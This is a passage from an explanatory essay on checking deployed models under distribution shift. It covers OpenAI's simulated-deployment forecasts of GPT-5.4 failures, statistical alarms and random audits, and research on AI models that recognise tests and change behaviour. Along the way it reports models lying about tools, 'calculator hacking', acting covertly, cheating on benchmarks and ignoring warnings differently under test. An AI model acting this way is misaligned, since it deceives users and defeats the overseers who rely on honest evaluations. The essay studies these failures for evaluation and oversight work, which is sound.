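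van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a version of this for a model with one yes-or-no input. If nobody had the treatment before, doctors now give it to the high-risk group, and it lowers risk in both groups, then the AUC must fall. They also describe the reverse. A hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have done, and the model's AUC rises.

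A lower AUC after release can therefore mean that the model generalises badly or that its use is saving lives. To find out which, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without the model, for example from a trial in which only some doctors see the predictions.

### Simulating a deployment before release

When a company replaces its language model every few months, conversations with the last model are a good source of test cases for the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They picked random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut off each conversation after that message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply, and another language model labeled it for 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content or false claims about what a tool returned. The share of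 replies with a given label was the forecast rate of that failure. After release, they used the same automatic graders to label a sample of the new model's real replies.

In the study, OpenAI measured its own system, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API developers, conversations with attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

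These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

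(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something.)

### Were the forecasts any good?

OpenAI already had a test, Challenging Prompts, made of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it gave no prediction. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right about 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts about 7, but ten changes over three releases are weak evidence that the simulation predicts better.

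Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are over 100 times as common as others and the common ones mostly stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

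Williams and colleagues formally compared the simulation with the previous rates, using a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed counts improbable. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). A few common failures dominate that average. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, so the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good in general.

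They point out that the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, anyone who assumes no change must be wrong by at least that factor on these 11, and nobody can pick them out before release. A developer can only see where the simulation *predicts* a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight rates moved in the predicted direction. (The 92% comes from comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels some errors common to both.)

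The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in use as in the simulation. The simulation had predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the launch. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the launch but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the simulation's narrow advantage over the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

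### Changed inputs and an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation from how it does in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulation a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. With $r$ for the rate of some failure,

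$$\frac{r_{\text{old conversations}}}{r_{\text{in use}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old conversations}}}{r_{\text{new conversations}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new conversations}}}{r_{\text{in use}}}.$$

The left-hand side is the total forecast error. The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares the simulation with real use on the same kind of conversations, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The two factors can partly cancel.

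The second factor caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service. They have since fixed that software.

The theorems about distribution shift don't cover this kind of error, because they all compare one function $f$ on two distributions. A language model that can search the web doesn't give the same answer to the same conversation if the search returns something else. The X-ray classifier would have a similar problem if the hospital's software compressed the images before passing them to the classifier and the test software didn't.

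Tools are harder to simulate when a model edits files and runs programs. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, though a better judge might still tell the sessions apart.

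The small effect of changed inputs is encouraging, but it was observed in modest updates to one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities. They also tested a larger shift by starting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. People without access to OpenAI's traffic could therefore get rough estimates, at least for chat.

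Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. For a typical failure, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks within one deployment than between successive models, although the biggest changes came with new models. They can't explain the weekly variation, because OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions and other settings during those weeks. This was fluctuation rather than steady decay, but it can still make a held-out estimate out of date without a new release. Part of the forecast error may therefore depend on which two weeks of GPT-5.4's traffic the team happened to measure.

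### Can a model tell the simulation from real use?

A test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. To measure how recognisable their simulation was, Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and had a fresh copy of it classify each full transcript as real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

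They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness. In 0.018% of real conversations, the model stated that it was in an alignment test, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about how it was being overseen, which they call metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of the test transcripts. On all three measures, the simulation's rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

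This is good evidence that the simulated conversations lack the usual giveaways, which is unsurprising because real users wrote them. The results are for chat with GPT-5.2, and a later model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not, such as an odd response from a simulated tool.

### Random audits after release

The simplest check after release is to label a random sample of stored cases, which, as with the hospital's X-rays, needs no assumption about how conditions have changed. Williams and colleagues audited a sample of about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's conversations, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They found none. To work out what this rules out, they assumed that the automated audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and gave each a tenth of a 5% risk of error.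 The smallest rate $\theta$ that the audit can rule out then satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10},$$

which gives about 1 in 35,000. If a single occurrence were enough and there were only one kind to look for, the $3/n$ rule would give about 1 in 233,000. The assumption that ten occurrences are enough is hard to check. The main evidence for it is that the same kind of audit, applied in retrospect, would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, and that was a fairly common failure.

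### Alarms that allow constant checking

If the hospital tests every week whether the error rate has risen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability. They calculate an upper limit on the expected loss from the held-out data. After each labelled case in deployment, they update a lower limit on the average expected loss so far, and they raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a version with a tolerance margin, so that small increases don't trigger an alarm.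 If the average expected loss never rises above the permitted level, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$.

One can see how such a guarantee is possible by imagining a gambler who bets that the classifier has got worse. The exact upper limit for 50 errors in 1,000 was 6.3%. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, after each labelled X-ray, multiplies it by

$$\frac{0.10}{0.063} \approx 1.59 \ \text{ for an error,} \qquad \frac{0.90}{0.937} \approx 0.96 \ \text{ for a correct answer.}$$

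If the chance of an error is 6.3% on every X-ray, these factors average 1 and the game is fair; if the chance is lower, the gambler tends to lose. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, which also limits the false alarms of Majumdar's betting detector, the capital has a probability of at most 1/20 of *ever* reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the capital after every X-ray and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. The 6.3% limit has a 5% risk of being too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

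The detection delay depends on how much worse the classifier gets. If the error rate is 10% from the start, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 300 labelled X-rays. At 15%, it takes about 85. At 8%, the capital hardly grows, and the alarm may never sound. A gambler who bet on 8% instead of 10% would detect the increase to 8%, but only after about 1,300 X-rays.

A late change takes much longer to detect. After 1,000 X-rays with a 5% error rate, the gambler has lost nearly everything, and would need about 1,800 more at 10% to recover and reach 20. Averages over the whole deployment are also slow to show a late change, because the early good results dilute the later bad ones. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. With so many tests, a false alarm will come eventually, so the guarantee now covers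 only the average time until the first one. For that average to be at least 10,000 X-rays, each test's gambler must reach 10,000 instead of 20, and the typical delay in detecting a rise to 10% is then about 930 labelled X-rays. A hospital that labels 20 random X-rays a day would need almost seven weeks.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) notes that this kind of test needs a stream of labelled cases, though it needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Labels can be slow to arrive as well as expensive. If a model predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, the labels arrive a month after the predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also monitoring how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. A drop in performance on that outcome would be an early warning, but the guarantee would then cover only five-day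 survival.

Selection can invalidate the guarantee here too. A hospital might monitor several alert thresholds and switch to one that hasn't yet raised an alarm. The guarantee in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) holds over time for each threshold separately, but not for all the thresholds together.

### Errors that nobody records

An alarm shows that the loss has risen but doesn't identify the cause. The patients, the scanner and the doctors' definition of pneumonia may all have changed in the same month. The hospital can test some explanations, for example by asking its doctors to relabel last year's X-rays. If the classifier's error rate on those X-rays is higher with the new labels than with the old ones, the definition has probably changed.

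Missing labels are a worse problem, because they can make a model look better than it is. For example, the pneumonia classifier missed 23 of 100 cases and raised 27 false alarms among 900 other patients. If doctors follow up only the 104 patients it flagged, they will find the 27 false alarms but not the 23 pneumonia patients who were sent home, so the hospital will count 27 errors instead of 50. A random audit avoids this only if it includes X-rays that the classifier called healthy.

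The sepsis studies have the same kind of gap. The definition in the four-system study requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having it, and a low score for that patient counts as a success. The AUC also leaves out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation.

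In OpenAI's study, the same graders produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If they overlook some kind of deception, both figures omit it, and the forecast can look accurate while the real rate is much higher. Williams and colleagues had validated the graders beforehand, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on signs of intent in the model's written reasoning. A future model's reasoning might not contain those signs.

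## Systems that behave differently when tested

Besides the user's question, a language model's input contains instructions, earlier messages and any tool responses, some of which may look different in a test. If the model answers differently when a conversation looks like a test, its held-out loss can be a poor guide to its loss in use, even if the evaluators drew their questions at random from the ones that users ask. The test setting is then itself a difference between $P$ and $Q$, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

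Suppose the model takes a share $a$ of test conversations for tests, and also a share $b$ of real ones. Let $\ell_T$ be its expected loss on conversations that it takes for tests and $\ell_U$ its expected loss on the others. If the two sets of conversations are otherwise alike, then $L_P = a\ell_T + (1-a)\ell_U$ and $L_Q = b\ell_T + (1-b)\ell_U$, so

$$L_Q - L_P = (a-b)\,(\ell_U - \ell_T).$$

Here $a-b$ measures how well the model distinguishes tests from use, and $\ell_U - \ell_T$ measures how much its behaviour changes between them. If the model recognises every test but behaves the same in both settings, the estimate is unaffected.

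For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the requests it classifies as tests and 5% of the rest. If it classifies 80% of tests and 10% of real requests as tests, its harm rate is about 1.1% in testing and 4.5% in use. Testing would still show that the model can give harmful answers, because it classifies a fifth of the tests as real use.

### When every test misses the condition

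Test recognition is a special case of a simpler problem. Suppose a system fails only under some condition, which occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tests. As with rare failures, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss the condition is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$, the chance that a test meets the condition, is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 tests all miss it about 90% of the time, however common the condition is in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows constantly. If the condition is that no test is taking place, and the model recognises tests perfectly, then $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of tests will reveal the behaviour.

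Srivastava turns this into an impossibility result for black-box evaluation, in which the evaluator can observe a model's answers but not its internal workings. Let the condition occur in at least a fraction $\delta$ of deployment cases, and let it raise the expected loss by $\Delta$. For any method of estimating the deployment loss from $n$ independent tests, there is a model on which the expected error of the estimate is at least

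$$\frac{\delta\Delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The bound follows from comparing a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except under the condition. Their deployment losses differ by at least $\delta\Delta$. When all the tests miss the condition, the evaluator gets the same results from both models and must give both the same estimate. The estimate's errors for the two models then add up to at least $\delta\Delta$, so they average at least $\delta\Delta/2$. (The published formula uses a smaller value, so its bound is conservative.) If the condition is present in half of deployment, always makes the unsafe model fail there and occurs in 1 in 10,000 tests, the estimate from 1,000 tests must be off by at least 23 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

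Srivastava also proves a bound for an adaptive evaluator, who chooses each question based on earlier answers, by spreading the condition so evenly over all possible questions that every choice has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of meeting it. But the condition is then just as rare in deployment, on average, so the bound is only about 0.02 percentage points when $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator has 100 questions. To make the condition rare for an adaptive evaluator but common in deployment, Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption. The deployment environment must hold a secret without which nobody can produce the condition in feasible computing time.

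The paper also calculates how many test cases are enough for an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals. This result offers limited reassurance because the proof uses test cases to estimate the loss under the condition, and almost none of those cases meet the condition when $\varepsilon$ is small. Srivastava acknowledges that the negative results concern models built to be as hard to test as possible. These results don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

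Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, finds a similar limit, starting from the concern that developers of large models can no longer be sure they kept the test questions out of training. A model that has memorised the test answers and guesses elsewhere gets the same test results as a model that is right everywhere. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only those results can estimate performance accurately if and only if the distribution is close to one with few distinct inputs, in which case the test can cover nearly all the inputs that matter. He also studies evaluators who can ask the model further questions, and connects this to methods for checking a computer program by comparing its outputs on related inputs.

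### The 2020 debate about random checks

Six years earlier, AI safety researchers had argued about how much of this problem careful sampling could remove. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) considered the usual practice of training a model on questions with known answers, such as past forecasts, and then applying it to different ones, such as forecasts for the coming years. How the model handles the new questions depends on quirks of its training that nobody chose. Christiano proposed having people answer a random sample of the new questions. Developers would train the model on those answers and use it only for the rest of the pool. People would then generalize from the old questions to the new ones, and the model would only have to handle i.i.d. samples. If there was too much old data for anyone to study, he suggested searching for background notes that would let people answer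 as if they had studied the data.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that a model trained on $N$ answers and then used for $10N$ more could still fail catastrophically. Suppose it gives a disastrous answer with probability 1 in $10N$. It then has about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers in $N$ training questions, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in $10N$ uses. The failure only has to be rare, so this can happen even if the model can't tell training from use. Christiano agreed that his method bounds only the average quality of the answers and that rare failures need some other remedy. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, sided with Kokotajlo.

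In a longer reply, Hubinger doubted that the data could ever be truly i.i.d. He argued that training and deployment always differ in at least one way, because developers use only the deployment cases to make real decisions, and a deceptive model's objective might give more weight to those cases. He therefore attributed the safety benefit to what he called verifiability, rather than to i.i.d. data. Under Christiano's scheme, people can check any answer the model gives, and checking a random selection gives them a representative sample of its behaviour in use.

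A commenter answered that this was the same as i.i.d. validation. Randomly dividing deployment cases into checked and unchecked ones makes the two groups statistically alike, so the ordinary theorem carries results from the checked cases to the unchecked ones. The commenter added that random checks share its weaknesses, since they fail if the model can predict which answers people will check. Hubinger accepted this weakness but thought real randomness would not be hard to arrange.

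The commenter seems right about the mathematics, since a random check of stored answers is a sample from a fixed pool, like the one from the hospital's archive. But Hubinger's description highlights the order of events, which the phrase "i.i.d. validation" easily hides. Suppose someone draws 1,000 of a model's answers to check only after it has given all 10,000. When the model gave its answers, nothing distinguished the ones that would later be checked. Unlike a test run before release, this check therefore keeps its guarantee even for a model that recognises every conventional test.

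The two also agreed that the checked cases, but not necessarily the training data, must match the deployment cases. Like Christiano, Hubinger granted that random checks provide assurance about the average case but not the worst case. If exactly one of the 10,000 answers is disastrous, a random check of 1,000 misses it 90% of the time. When the answers are actions that take effect at once, even a check that finds the disastrous one may come too late.

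They differed more seriously over what counts as a check. Hubinger suggested that people could accept an answer because the model's justification convinced them, without working out the right answer themselves. The commenter replied that this assumes convincing answers are true. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that other proposals for supervising advanced AI already rely on much the same assumption. If the checkers accept wrong answers, the theorem limits only how often the model gives answers they would reject.

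### Guarantees that never assumed i.i.d. data

Some theories of prediction don't assume i.i.d. data. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer could fully carry out. It considers every computable explanation of the data, gives simpler ones more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If the correct explanation starts with weight $w$, the method's total log loss exceeds that explanation's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence and however its parts depend on one another.

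This setting has no fixed distribution, so there can be no distribution shift. Yet the bound limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. With $w = 2^{-100}$ the limit is about 69, and a single prediction could reach it by giving a probability of 1 in $10^{30}$ to something that was certain to happen. Errors during training are usually harmless, but some errors in use do great harm. An explanation that makes the same predictions as the correct one until an error would be very harmful would keep its weight until then. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its measure of loss doesn't depend on how much harm an error does.

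### How well models recognise tests

The worst-case results don't show whether real models can tell tests from use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, on which the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

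Some of this success may come from distinguishing types of task. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a judge that called every chat a test would get an AUC of about 0.60. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Differences between the models that wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in their test-likeness scores. This effect persisted when the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages, which may be a problem for deployment simulations because they keep an older model's earlier replies.

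Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Still, evaluation awareness is fairly clearly rising. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

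### Recognition that models don't mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on one kind of test. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they have less opportunity to do so, so the low rate doesn't show that they recognise fewer tests.

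When a model's internals are public, researchers can look inside it for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts, one presented as coming from a real user and the other from an evaluator, and measured the average difference in the model's internal activity. They then scored new prompts by where they fell along that difference. In each of six models, the score at the best layer separated real users' prompts from prompts in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 of the honesty-test prompts three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's answers gave no verbal sign that it had recognised a test. The internal score hardly predicted which answers would give one, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer and mostly no better than for a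 random direction.

This evidence is only suggestive. Picking the best of many layers inflates the AUC, and some layers did worse than chance. Honesty-test prompts also differ from ordinary ones in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity towards the evaluator side, at least three models mentioned more often that they were being tested, so the direction is related to recognition of tests.

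*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines silent recognition as an internal state that reflects the recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to acknowledge it. The paper describes a model deliberately built to have this property, so that researchers know when recognition is present and can check whether their detection methods work. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

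A count of remarks about tests is therefore a poor estimate of $a$ in the formula for the gap. The fraction $\varepsilon$ is just as uncertain, because if a model recognises the tests that it doesn't mention, $\varepsilon$ could be far smaller than the share of tests without a remark.

### When behaviour changes too

Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that test recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only whether the model takes the situation for a test.

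*Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention tests more openly in their written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those mentions and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in use, where the models would have less reason to suspect a test.

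A smaller experiment suggests that this sensitivity varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models an opportunity to cheat, with and without a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The statement lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, and peralice judged it about as prone as Opus 5.5 to overclaiming and taking advantage of weak grading. Its low cheating rate may therefore reflect that kind of test more than the model's honesty in general. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

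Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming sessions. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

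The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because the warning itself then looked like something to resist. These figures are observational, so some feature of the harder cases could have caused both the wrong inference and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so ordinary distribution shift may account for part of the gap.

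The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real sessions, though six models are too few to show how reliably the test would rank a new one.
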